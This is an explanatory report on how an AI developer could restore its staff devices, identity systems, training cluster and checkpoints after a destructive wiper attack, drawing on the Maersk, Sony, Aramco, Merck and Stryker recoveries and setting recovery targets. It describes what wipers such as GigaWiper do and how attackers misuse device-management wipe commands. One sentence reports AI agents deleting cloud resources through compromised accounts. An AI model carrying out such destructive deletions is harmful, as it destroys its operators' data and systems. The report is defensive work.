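# Recovering AI Developers and Compute Clusters from Destructive Cyberattacks

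## What a destructive attack does to an AI developer

A destructive cyberattack is an intrusion into a computer network to make data or machines unusable. Attackers usually use a wiper, which is software or a misused administrative command that destroys data they have no intention of restoring. States and groups linked to them have used wipers against companies for more than a decade, most damagingly in the NotPetya attack of 2017, and most knowledge about recovery comes from ordinary firms such as shipping lines and manufacturers. A company that trains large AI models would have to rebuild the same kinds of laptops and login servers as those firms, but it also has a very large computing cluster and, in that cluster's storage, a partly trained model that may exist in only a few copies.

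We mostly have to infer whether anyone would attack an AI developer in this way. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck Russia's biggest data centre. The strike was one of a series that appeared to target Moscow's plans to develop AI, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. At least one government therefore seems to consider a rival's AI computing worth destroying. But these were physical attacks in an open war, so they can't be used to estimate the odds of a cyberattack on a company elsewhere.

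### What there is to lose

A developer might train a model with one trillion parameters for 100 days on 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The run would use 10 million accelerator-days, and nearly all the value of that work would end up in a set of files.

The most important of these hold the weights, the numbers a model has learned, which are all that anyone needs to run it. The example model has a trillion weights, which fill about two terabytes at two bytes each. Training also requires the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, which is usually larger than the weights. Adam, a widely used algorithm, keeps two running averages per weight, so the example run has another two trillion numbers to store. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training run, containing the weights and whatever else the run needs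 to continue. With a checkpoint from the end of day 60, the developer can restart the run from the beginning of day 61.

A developer that loses its checkpoints in an attack but keeps the weights still has a working model. However, it cannot resume training exactly where it stopped, because the checkpoints also contained the optimizer state. The optimizer must first rebuild its statistics, which takes time and may make training less stable.

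### What a wiper does

GigaWiper, a Windows program that Microsoft (2026) analysed in July, is a well-documented current example of destructive malware. Microsoft began finding wiped networks in October 2025 and traced the damage to this program, which combines spying with destruction. Its operator controls it with numbered commands, several of which ruin the machine in different ways.

One command removes the partition tables, which record where each region of a disk begins, from every drive except the one that holds Windows. It then overwrites the contents of all the drives and forces a restart, leaving the computer unable to start. Another command overwrites only the Windows drive, several times with different patterns. A third imitates ransomware by encrypting the victim's files with a random key and changing the desktop wallpaper, but it leaves no ransom note and doesn't save the key,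 so not even the attacker can decrypt the files. A fourth, the mildest, disables Windows' recovery functions and deletes the files the system needs to start, but may leave the owner's documents on the disk.

Microsoft concluded that a single group had assembled the tool from at least three older pieces of malware. SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older tools* (2026) noted that one of them, the ransomware family Crucio, had earlier been associated with Iran-linked groups that target Israeli organisations.

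For recovery, GigaWiper's spying features deserve as much attention as its wiping features. The program can record the screen, give a remote operator control of the keyboard and mouse, and clear the machine's event logs. An intruder who watches administrators at work for a few weeks can learn where the backups are before destroying anything. Clearing the logs makes it harder for investigators to establish when the intrusion began, which they need to know to choose a backup they can trust.

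Overwriting erases magnetic disks effectively but not flash drives, which do not overwrite data in place (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026, *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST). A forensic laboratory might therefore recover fragments from a wiped flash drive. But a developer should not count on repeating that for thousands of drives and then reassembling a checkpoint whose pieces were spread across them.

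An attacker doesn't need malicious software either. Companies administer staff laptops and phones through a device manager, which normally includes a command to reset a lost or stolen device. In the March 2026 attack on the medical-technology firm Stryker, the intruders used that command on the company's own devices, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. Stryker found no indication of ransomware or malware, according to AHA's *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack*. Antivirus software does little to stop such an attack, because the order to erase is a legitimate command from the company's own device manager.

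Ransomware, wipers and theft call for different remedies. Ordinary ransomware encrypts data and offers the key for sale, so the victim can negotiate, and the criminal has a commercial reason to make the key work. A wiper destroys data without offering a key, so its victim has nobody to pay and can restore the data only from a backup that survived the attack. Theft leaves the owner's copy in place. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949, which took over user accounts and copied files out of its victims' cloud storage. If the stolen files were an AI developer's weights, a rival would have the model, and no backup would undo the theft.

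Real attacks mix these types. Storm-0501, a criminal group described in an earlier report by Microsoft (2025), copied a company's data out of its cloud, deleted the data and the backups there, and then demanded money. The motive was extortion, but the people who had to restore the systems were still dealing with a destructive attack.

### The four layers of the estate

An AI developer's computers fall roughly into four layers, and the loss of each one hurts in its own way.

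The outermost layer is staff devices and office systems, including laptops, email, chat and shared documents. If a wiper erases these, employees cannot work or easily reach one another, and the recovery plan and emergency phone list may be on the machines that no longer start. The training run could continue for a while, since it doesn't need laptops. GigaWiper would do most of its damage in this layer, because it runs on Windows and large training clusters generally run Linux. Reinstalling office machines is tedious but well understood. After the Stryker attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices.

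The office systems depend on the identity system and the control plane. The identity system, such as Microsoft's Active Directory or its cloud counterpart Entra ID, decides who may log in and what each account may do. The control plane is the set of systems that administer other systems, such as cloud consoles, device managers and the schedulers that assign work to a cluster. They hold little data but control everything else. If an attacker destroys them, staff cannot log in even to undamaged machines. An attacker who takes them over can issue delete commands that look like an administrator's. The account that issues the commands need not belong to a person. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks driven by AI agents that deleted cloud resources through compromised service principals, which are accounts for programs.

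Losing this layer can also amount to losing the data. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that an attacker who can disable all of a customer's accounts, or delete the key that decrypts a backup, can cut the customer off from its data without touching the backup.

An attack can also disable the clusters and the network that joins them. With eight accelerators per server, a common arrangement, the example developer has 12,500 servers, each with its own operating system and drivers, plus the switches between them. A wiper leaves this equipment physically intact, but it either won't start or starts in a state that nobody trusts. The developer loses calendar time, and each idle day means 100,000 accelerator-days of lost training.

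Such attacks have already happened. *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth* (Eriksen) describes a program that wipes entire clusters managed by Kubernetes, which is widely used software for running programs across many machines. Its operators were a criminal group called TeamPCP, whose worm spread through poorly secured cloud services and erased systems set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi, Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March. AI developers therefore face this threat from criminal groups as well as states. The worm spared machines in other countries only because its creators chose to limit the wiping to those settings.

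Storage is the innermost layer, and losses there may be permanent. It holds the checkpoints, the training data and the code. A developer can reinstall a server and can usually buy another, but if an attack on day 60 erases every checkpoint of the example run, the developer has to repeat 60 days of training, or 6 million accelerator-days. Code is somewhat safer because engineers keep working copies on their laptops, but these don't help if the attack reaches the laptops too. The weights of a finished model that customers already use are also stored on many serving machines, while those of a half-trained model are not.

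The reach of an attack depends heavily on which layer the attacker controls. Wiping a few hundred laptops affects only those laptops, but an attacker who controls the identity system and the control plane can often reach all the other layers.

### Accidental failure and deliberate destruction

A destructive attack can delete an AI developer's data and its backups together, which the usual protections against breakdowns are not designed to prevent. Among 100,000 accelerators something fails several times a day, so training software saves checkpoints often, swaps in a spare server and carries on. This ability to continue after accidental hardware or software failures is called fault tolerance. It works because accidents are local and largely independent: a burnt-out chip in one rack does not affect a disk in the next building. If accidents destroy any given copy of a checkpoint with a probability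 of one per cent a year, the probability of losing three independent copies in the same year is one in a million. But if one administrator account can delete all three, and an attacker has a one per cent chance of capturing it, the probability of losing everything is at least one per cent, ten thousand times higher. A fourth copy under the same account would not lower it. Microsoft described how the group Storm-0501 used a single account with the highest level of privilege to delete both original data and the means of restoring it, including disk snapshots, virtual-machine restore points, whole storage accounts and backup containers.

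### Copies that survive, and the terms of recovery

Some common kinds of copy protect data less than they seem to. Replication writes the same data to a second site, often in real time, and generally copies deletions and overwrites just as quickly. A snapshot stores only what has changed since a base copy, and Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that snapshots are often unusable if the base is lost. Even a complete backup is exposed while it stays connected. James L's NCSC article *Offline backups in an online world* reports numerous incidents in which ransomware encrypted both the original data and the USB and network drives that held its backups.

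A copy is harder to destroy if it is immutable or offline. No account, including an administrator's, can change or delete an immutable copy before a set date. If the developer locks its day-60 checkpoint until day 120, the file is still there on day 61 even if the attacker has every password in the company. The lock must apply to administrators because attackers can gain their rights. Storm-0501 used administrator rights to remove some storage immutability policies and delete the data they protected, but it could not delete data where the policies stayed in place. The group then tried to encrypt what remained and delete the key, but Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. An offline copy has no network connection to the systems it protects. For example, the developer could keep the day-60 checkpoint on tapes in a vault at another site.

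A restore point is the dated, saved state from which a developer restores a system. The newest one is not always the right one, because it may have been saved during the attacker's dwell time, the time an attacker spends inside a network before being noticed or acting. If intruders entered the example developer's network on day 40 and struck on day 60, any software image saved in those 20 days may contain their tools. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe this as poisoning, where the victim rebuilds from an infected copy and the attacker quickly regains control. Staff therefore restore and check systems in an isolated recovery environment, a separate, clean set of machines and accounts, before they reconnect anything.

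Organisations use two numbers to state how much downtime and lost work they will accept. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time a system may stay down after an attack. With an RTO of ten days for the cluster, a developer hit on day 60 must be training again by day 70. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent work, measured in time, that the organisation accepts losing. An RPO of six hours for checkpoints means the example developer is willing to repeat up to 600,000 accelerator-hours of training. NIST's glossary entry *RPO* defines the term as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage, which is the same idea in slightly different words.

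A developer can easily compute its RPO from the wrong copies. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every half hour to storage that an administrator can erase, and once a week someone moves one to an offline vault. The developer would lose at most about half an hour of work to a hardware fault, but it may lose a week of work to an attacker with administrator rights.

Setback is the calendar time by which an attack delays a developer's next model. If the cluster is down for 10 days and the newest usable checkpoint was a day old when the attack came, the setback is 11 days. This assumes that training then resumes at full speed and that the attack does not delay the rest of the company by more than 11 days.

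## How companies recovered from state wiper attacks

Since 2012, wipers linked to states have hit at least six large companies whose recoveries outsiders can roughly date: the oil producer Saudi Aramco, the film studio Sony Pictures, the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck, the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar (attacked in 2023) and the medical-technology firm Stryker.

Published recovery times range from ten days to three months, and much of that variation comes from differences in what was counted. Staff may be able to log in weeks before the last laptop is rebuilt, and a company may be taking orders by hand before either happens. It is therefore safer to give separate recovery dates for the identity system, core operations and all IT systems. Maersk is the only company for which all three can be dated with any confidence.

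### Saudi Aramco (2012)

On 15 August 2012, the Shamoon wiper disabled about 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. It replaced the data on each hard drive with an image, according to *Shamoon (2012)*, a case summary from NATO CCDCOE, a cyber-defence research centre. US intelligence officials blamed Iran but offered no specific evidence. The summary attributes the release to an insider with privileged access to the network. Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012) reports that a spokesman disputed this in December, saying no Aramco employees or contractors had taken part.

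Aramco said it had restored all its main internal network services by 25 August, ten days after the attack, according to The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012). Meanwhile, it took its website down for a few days and suspended remote access. Ten days is believable for central services, but it probably leaves out much of the work, since a network can be running again long before staff have reinstalled 30,000 workstations. It is unclear when the last workstation came back or how much the recovery cost.

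Oil exploration and production continued throughout because, Aramco said, they ran on isolated networks. This isolation probably helped the company more than the speed of its repairs. An AI developer would find isolation harder to arrange, because its researchers start jobs and read results on the cluster from their office laptops all day. The office and cluster networks therefore need some connection, which an attacker can try to use.

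### Sony Pictures (2014)

Attackers had been inside Sony Pictures' network for months when they launched a wiper at about 7 a.m. Pacific time on 24 November 2014. Elkind (2015) reported in *Sony Pictures* that within an hour the wiper had erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. It overwrote the data in seven ways, then destroyed the software each machine needed to start. The US government blamed North Korea, which objected to a forthcoming Sony comedy about a plot to kill its leader.

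Although roughly half of Sony's machines escaped, employees had to communicate by fax and posted notices, and the studio paid its 7,000 staff with paper cheques. Some employees went back to old BlackBerry phones, and the payroll office cut cheques on an old machine, according to Business Insider's *Behind The Scenes, Sony Was A Complete Mess After The Attack*.

Sony Pictures' network was still down more than six weeks after the attack, according to Southeast Missourian's *Sony Pictures CEO had no playbook for hack on studio*. In January, Sony told Japanese regulators that several critical systems, including most of the studio's financial and accounting applications, would stay offline until early February, about ten weeks after the attack, according to NBC News' *Sony Hack*. No public source confirms that Sony met that forecast.

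Sony spent an estimated $15 million on investigation and repair by the end of December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony says studio hack cost it $15 million in fiscal third quarter* (2015). Soon afterwards, the company published a larger figure of $35 million, reported in eWeek's *Sony Pegs Initial Cyber-Attack Losses at $35 Million*. Sony called the effect on its annual results immaterial, which was accurate for a parent company expecting more than $60 billion in revenue.

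These sums are a poor measure of the damage. The intruders copied the data before erasing it, and over the next three weeks they published unfinished scripts, private emails and more than 47,000 Social Security numbers. Five films also appeared on piracy sites.

### Maersk (2017)

Maersk's recovery is the best documented of the five, although the accounts disagree about many of the numbers. NotPetya was a wiper disguised as ransomware. Its operators spread it through an update to MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax program. In February 2018 the US, British and other allied governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces how NotPetya reached Maersk. A server in the company's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June 2017. On 26 June an administrator logged in to that server, which let the malware capture the administrator's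 credentials. The attack began the next day, and the malware spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes.

In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, explained that those credentials belonged to a domain administrator, whose rights extended across the company. This access enabled much of the damage. Banks guessed that NotPetya would have affected 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if nobody had held permanent administrator rights. By his count, it destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. It also disabled printing, file sharing and the system that managed Maersk's virtual machines.

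#### What survived

NotPetya ran on Windows. It did not infect Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or storage network (which connects servers to shared disks), Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Staff could therefore restore data from backups, but this was difficult because the index of those backups was on an infected server.

Accounts differ on whether Maersk lost all its backups. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reports that the team found backups for most individual servers. Other accounts say that Maersk lost them all. Andrew Powell, who became the company's security chief a year after the attack, said that NotPetya was built to destroy online backups. The accounts are compatible if Maersk kept much of its application data but lost what it needed to use that data. The most serious such loss was its identity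 system.

Maersk ran Active Directory on about 150 servers called domain controllers. Each held a copy of the directory, so the company could restore failed controllers as long as at least one survived. NotPetya wiped every controller it could reach. Recovery staff in England telephoned offices around the world until they found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it off the network before the attack.

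The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the Ghanaian staff lacked visas for Britain, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the data to a colleague, who carried it to England.

Greenberg places the surviving controller in Ghana, but Banks and Powell both place it in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks's version deserves some weight because he directed the recovery. Greenberg's is more detailed and also includes a stop in Nigeria, which may be how the two places became confused. The accounts agree that a power cut saved the machine, leaving Maersk with an offline copy of its directory that it had not planned. Banks estimated that the copy shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

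#### How Maersk rebuilt

Maersk first disconnected its global network. This took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, though Banks remembered the full shutdown taking six to eight. Banks then had to choose between repairing the infected computers and reinstalling everything. Microsoft broke the encryption, but each computer had its own key, and finding the first took 22,000 hours of computing time, according to Darknet Diaries. At that rate, decrypting 49,000 computers would have taken more than a billion hours. Banks chose to reinstall from a new, hardened version of Windows, which he believed saved eight to ten days compared with waiting for antivirus companies to produce a cure.

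As many as 600 Maersk and Deloitte staff worked at the English recovery centre at one time. They wanted to distribute the new Windows installation to offices on USB sticks, but shops didn't stock enough, so Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the files over their own networks to local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs so that the engineers could work on servers. Office phones and email were down, so employees organised themselves in WhatsApp groups on their own mobiles.

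Maersk contained the attack on 28 June and accepted bookings from existing customers on 29 June, according to its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017). Operations gradually moved closer to normal during the week of 3 to 9 July. Six of its nine businesses had kept running normally because the malware affected only the container-related ones.

The table combines these dates with the accounts of Banks, Powell, Deloitte and others. Day 0 is 27 June, and the calendar dates from day 9 onwards are approximate.

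| Day | Date in 2017 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 June | Attack contained |
| 2 | 29 June | Bookings from existing customers |
| 3 | 30 June | Intact copy of Active Directory in hand |
| 9 | 6 July | Active Directory rebuilt; 2,000 laptops ready |
| 10 | 7 July | End of the main reinstallation, according to Maersk's chairman |
| 13–14 | 10–11 July | All global applications restored |
| 28 | 25 July | All laptops rebuilt |
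| 35 | 1 August | Entire technology estate rebuilt, according to Deloitte |
| 60–90 | Late August to late September | Business fully back to normal |

#### Nine days, ten days or five weeks

Maersk's nine-day recovery covered only Active Directory. According to Banks's breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), Maersk spent up to three days obtaining the surviving copy and rebuilt the directory between days four and nine. A company with a planned offline copy could have skipped most of the first stage.

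The ten-day figure comes from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company had installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications "in a heroic effort over ten days", as ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reported. This can't be true if Banks is right that only 2,000 laptops were ready by day nine and that the rest took four weeks. The 2,500 applications are also about twice the 1,200 in Banks's count, perhaps because Snabe counted separate installations of the same program. Banks's account is more reliable because he ran the work and dated each stage. Snabe's ten days probably refer to the most intense period, when staff rebuilt most of the central servers.

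Deloitte, which worked on the recovery, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding the entire IT estate took five weeks. That fits well with Banks's figure of four weeks for laptops, since some other systems would have come later. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months, and Banks said in 2025 that the business was not fully back online for three months. These longer figures presumably include clearing backlogs and restoring less important applications, as well as rebuilding machines.

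Maersk took nine days to restore its identity systems, two weeks to restore its global applications and about five weeks to rebuild its machines. "Ten days" is therefore too optimistic an estimate of Maersk's recovery time to use for planning.

#### What it cost

In its interim report, Maersk estimated the damage at $200–300 million, most of it revenue lost in July. It narrowed the estimate to $250–300 million in its annual report, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Banks put the cost at $350 million in 2019, including $30 million for recovery itself. In 2025 he put it at $700 million before any lost revenue, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier figure. The annual report is the safest source because it is an official account written soon after the event.

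Lost business cost Maersk far more than repairs, according to both the filing's figures and Banks's from 2019. It would have cost even more if staff had been unable to work by hand. Terminal staff used paper records and took orders by WhatsApp and Gmail, and Snabe said shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent during the outage.

### Merck (2017)

NotPetya hit Merck the same day it hit Maersk. The public record of Merck's recovery is mostly about factories and lacks the detail needed for a timeline of how the company restored logins or servers.

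A month after the attack, Merck had largely restored its packaging operations and partly restored formulation, the stage at which it turns active ingredients into medicines. It was not yet producing those ingredients in bulk, SecurityWeek reported. Outside manufacturers had escaped the attack, and Merck continued to fill orders throughout. An outsider who looked only at deliveries would therefore have thought the recovery was further along than it was.

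NotPetya reduced Merck's sales into 2018. In the third quarter of 2017, Merck lost about $135 million of sales in certain markets, according to SecurityWeek. Merck (2017) disclosed that it also borrowed doses of its Gardasil 9 vaccine from a US government stockpile, which reduced that quarter's sales by about $240 million. It attributed the borrowing partly to the production shutdown and partly to unexpectedly high demand. Most of the $240 million was delayed rather than lost, because Merck would book the revenue when it replaced the doses. Merck lost about another $150 million of sales in 2018, according to BTW Media's *Merck and NotPetya*. Steinberg and colleagues put Merck's total losses at $870 million.

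The attack kept disrupting Merck after its computers were repaired, because a drug factory that stops must repeat its production steps and rebuild its stocks.

### Stryker (2026)

On 11 March 2026, Stryker told US regulators that an attack had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide (Stryker, 2026). Handala, an Iran-linked group, claimed responsibility.

At Stryker, the attackers misused Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing devices. Enrolled devices regularly contact Intune and carry out any commands waiting for them, so someone with an Intune administrator's rights can wipe devices on several continents without breaking into each one. The attackers therefore didn't need malware that copied itself from machine to machine, as NotPetya did.

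Nobody outside Stryker can say with confidence how many devices it lost. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Handala claimed to have wiped thousands of servers and mobile devices and to have stolen data. Attackers have reason to exaggerate, and Stryker's updates to customers between 13 and 23 March gave no count to check the claim against.

Stryker reported in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that its services on Amazon's and Google's clouds were unaffected, as were hospital products that ran on Linux or on customers' own equipment. One of the Amazon-hosted services that kept working used Entra ID to log users in. This suggests that Stryker did not have to rebuild its cloud directory from scratch, as Maersk had to with Active Directory. Stryker had still lost some control, since it later said its teams had worked to "regain access" and remove the intruder.

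Stryker first restored the systems that served customers. On 15 March, sales representatives were taking orders by hand where they could while staff brought electronic ordering back. In the week of 16 March, shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. By 23 March, twelve days after the attack, Stryker was bringing critical factories and production lines back into service. On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, it announced that manufacturing, ordering and distribution were fully restored. It also said the attack would materially affect its first-quarter results, without giving a sum, but kept its full-year forecast.

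Stryker also had to correct its early statement that it had found no malware. On 23 March it reported that investigators had found a malicious file, which the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines, but a company that began restoring systems based on its first findings would not have known about this tool.

### Comparing the recoveries

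| Company | What it lost | What survived | Identity restored | Core operations restored | Full estate restored | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | About 30,000 workstations | Oil production, on isolated networks | Unclear | Production never stopped; main network services in 10 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 3,262 PCs and 837 servers | About half of its machines | Unclear | Some critical systems expected after about 10 weeks | Unclear | $35 million at first estimate |
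| Maersk, 2017 | 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 servers | Linux, mainframes, storage network, one domain controller | 9 days | Some bookings in 2 days; global applications in 2 weeks | About 5 weeks for machines; 2–3 months for the business | $250–300 million |
| Merck, 2017 | Production systems; number of machines unclear | Outside manufacturers | Unclear | Packaging largely restored after a month; bulk ingredients later | Unclear | About $870 million |
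| Stryker, 2026 | Devices and data in its Microsoft systems; number disputed | Amazon and Google clouds, Linux products | Unclear | Critical factories returning after 12 days | 29 days, for manufacturing, ordering and distribution | Material in one quarter; no sum given |

Five cases are too few for a meaningful average, and the companies themselves supplied most of the recovery times. A company that wants to reassure customers and investors has a strong incentive to announce its recovery early and define it loosely, as Snabe's ten-day figure illustrates.

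The sample also leaves out the worst outcomes. All five companies were rich enough to hire as much help as they could find, and all five survived. Powell said that NotPetya damaged about 600 companies and hit two large, unnamed American ones harder than it hit Maersk, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). If those two took longer to recover, the published times underestimate how long a badly hit company should expect to need.

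None of the five companies was an AI developer, and none had to restart a computation that ran across thousands of servers at once. Their recovery times are reasonable evidence of how long an AI developer would need to restore laptops, logins and office applications, but weak evidence of how long it would need to restore its cluster. The example developer has 12,500 servers, about three times as many as Maersk reinstalled. But its servers are nearly identical, while Maersk's ran more than a thousand different applications, so it isn't obvious which job would take longer.

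The companies' hardware also still worked, so they could reinstall software on it. When attackers disabled Viasat satellite modems in 2022, the company had to ship replacements to many customers. An AI developer whose servers were disabled in the same way would have to wait for new equipment as well as for engineers to restore its systems.

### What the recoveries have in common

Most of the systems that survived did so because they were different from the systems under attack or not connected to them. Aramco's oil production ran on its own networks, Maersk's mainframes could not run NotPetya, and Stryker's hospital services ran in other companies' clouds. The public record does not show that a deliberately made offline backup saved any of these companies.

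This is mildly encouraging for an AI developer, whose cluster probably runs Linux while its offices run Windows or macOS, but relying on it would be a mistake. NotPetya's creators were aiming at Ukraine and had not prepared for Linux machines like Maersk's, whereas someone who set out to delay a particular AI developer would bring tools that work on Linux.

Companies could make little use of surviving data until they restored the systems needed to access it. Maersk still had many of its backups but could not readily use them because it had lost the index that located them and the directory that controlled access to them. If the example developer had to rebuild its identity system before it could run its cluster, and this took nine days, as it did at Maersk, the developer would lose 900,000 accelerator-days of training even if no files were lost. A procedure for restoring the identity system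 is therefore as important for training as for office work.

Every company whose recovery is documented in detail fell back on manual work, such as paper cheques at Sony and handwritten orders at Stryker. This kept revenue coming in and made repairs less urgent. An AI developer can also answer customers by phone and pay its staff by cheque, but it cannot train a model by hand. While its offices could probably tolerate a recovery as long as Maersk's, its training run would lose every day the cluster was down, unless the developer could rent another.

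The fast recoveries depended on outside help, which may not always be available. Maersk got help from Deloitte, IBM and Microsoft, and borrowed engineers from companies that NotPetya had not hit. It competed with other victims for these people, and at first could not find enough qualified staff to hire. Banks was not the first person to call Microsoft's chief executive that day. An attack on several AI developers at once would create a similar shortage, made worse because few outside consultants have rebuilt a large training cluster.

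Powell, a Maersk executive, said that the company's nine-day recovery of Active Directory was not good enough. He said companies should aim for 24 hours, since they can repair little else until it is back.

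## Setting recovery targets for an AI developer

Powell's 24-hour target for Active Directory is a recovery time objective (RTO) for one system. A developer needs an RTO for everything it may have to restore, and a recovery point objective (RPO) for everything that holds data.

Companies can misjudge which systems matter most. Before NotPetya, Maersk considered its ports, ships and containers mission-critical, but not its computer networks, so it gave the networks little protection, according to Dark Reading. During the recovery, it prioritized temperature-controlled shipments, presumably because their contents would spoil. An AI developer can use the same reasoning and first restore the systems that lose value fastest, along with anything they depend on.

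### What a lost hour costs

Suppose each of the example developer's 100,000 accelerators costs $2 an hour, either as rent or as a share of its purchase price and running costs. The cluster then costs $200,000 an hour, $4.8 million a day and about $34 million a week. The 100-day run costs $480 million.

The developer pays this rate both while the cluster is idle and while it repeats lost training. A ten-day outage and a day-old checkpoint therefore set training back 11 days, which costs $52.8 million.

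Real bills can be much larger. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That is about $1.7 million an hour, more than eight times the example developer's bill.

The cost of idle compute also leaves out the harm from releasing the next model late. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. It could therefore afford many idle weeks, but money would not stop a rival from releasing a better model in the meantime. Delay is hard to price, so the calculations below count only compute, which probably makes the resulting targets too lenient.

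An outage of customer service may cost more per hour than an idle cluster. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company would not lose all of this in a short outage, because some customers pay by the month. But even a quarter of that hourly revenue would exceed the hourly rent of Colossus 1.

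### How much training to risk

Frequent backups limit how much training an attack can destroy, but each backup costs something to make, store and check. Suppose the developer copies a checkpoint every *T* hours to storage that an attacker cannot erase, and each copy costs *c* dollars. A run of *H* hours then needs *H/T* copies. An attack at a random moment destroys *T*/2 hours of work on average, and each hour is worth *V* dollars. If the probability of such an attack during the run is *p*, the expected total cost is:

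*cH/T + pVT/2*

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*cH/pV*). For the example developer, *H* is 2,400 hours and *V* is $200,000. If a copy costs $1,000 and the chance of an attack is one per cent, both of which are guesses, the best interval is 49 hours.

| Time between copies | Cost of copies | Largest possible loss | Expected loss | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $400,000 | $1.2 million | $6,000 | $406,000 |
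| 24 hours | $100,000 | $4.8 million | $24,000 | $124,000 |
| 49 hours | $49,000 | $9.8 million | $49,000 | $98,000 |
| 1 week | $14,000 | $33.6 million | $168,000 | $182,000 |

Daily copies cost only $26,000 more in expectation than the cheapest schedule and halve the largest possible loss, so an RPO of 24 hours is a sensible choice for this developer.

Nobody knows the probability of an attack, but the best interval depends on its square root, so even a large error in the estimate changes the interval fairly little. If the probability were ten per cent, the best interval would fall only to about 15 hours. An RPO of six hours would make sense if an attack were that likely and the developer valued an hour's delay at about $1.3 million, which is possible for a company in a close race.

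The developer must also allow for the time it takes to make and check a copy. If copying and checking a checkpoint take two hours, the developer has to start a new copy every 22 hours to lose no more than 24 hours of work.

### Targets for each asset

The developer can choose an RTO by working backwards from the longest interruption it could accept. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), guidance from two international bodies of central banks and securities regulators, reproduces NIST's definitions of two useful terms. Maximum tolerable downtime is the total outage that a system's owner will accept. Work recovery time is the time staff need to check systems and data once the systems are running again. The RTO and work recovery time combined must not exceed the maximum tolerable downtime.

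Suppose the example developer can go at most 13 days without a training run it trusts, and staff need three days after the job restarts to confirm that the model is learning as it did before the attack. The RTO for training can then be at most ten days.

The targets below are judgements for the example developer, not an industry standard. They assume that it already sells access to finished models.

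| Asset | RTO | RPO | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and recovery passwords | 4 hours | Zero | An encrypted backup is useless without its key |
| Deployed weights | 12 hours | Zero | They don't change after release, so one good copy is enough |
| Identity system | 24 hours | 24 hours | Staff can repair little until they can log in |
| Customer service | 24 hours at reduced capacity; 7 days in full | 1 hour for account and billing records | It probably loses money fastest |
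| Code | 2 days | 1 hour | Engineers need it to rebuild the cluster, and it is small enough to copy often |
| Datasets | 8 days | Zero for data in the current run; 7 days for new data | Training cannot resume without them, but staff can usually collect recent data again |
| Running training job | 10 days | 24 hours | Each lost day costs $4.8 million |
| Experiment records | 14 days | 24 hours | Training can resume without most of them, but repeating lost experiments uses compute |

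The developer can restore some of these assets in parts. A training run reads its data in a planned order, so it can restart once the next portion of data is in place. Most experiment records can be restored later, but the settings of the current run are needed right away, so the developer should store them with each checkpoint.

An asset's RPO also has to be consistent with its RTO, as CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) advises operators. If the example developer backed up its code only once a week, engineers might have to rewrite several days of changes before they could use the code, which would make them miss the two-day RTO.

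### The order of recovery

The diagram shows what has to work before each system can return. The times are deadlines counted from the attack.

```
Keys and printed instructions (4 hours)
 |
 |-- Standby site with its own logins
 |     -> deployed weights (12 hours)
 |     -> customer service (24 hours)
 |
 |-- Identity system (day 1)
       -> control plane and code (day 2)
       -> servers, network and datasets (day 8)
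       -> training job (day 10)
```

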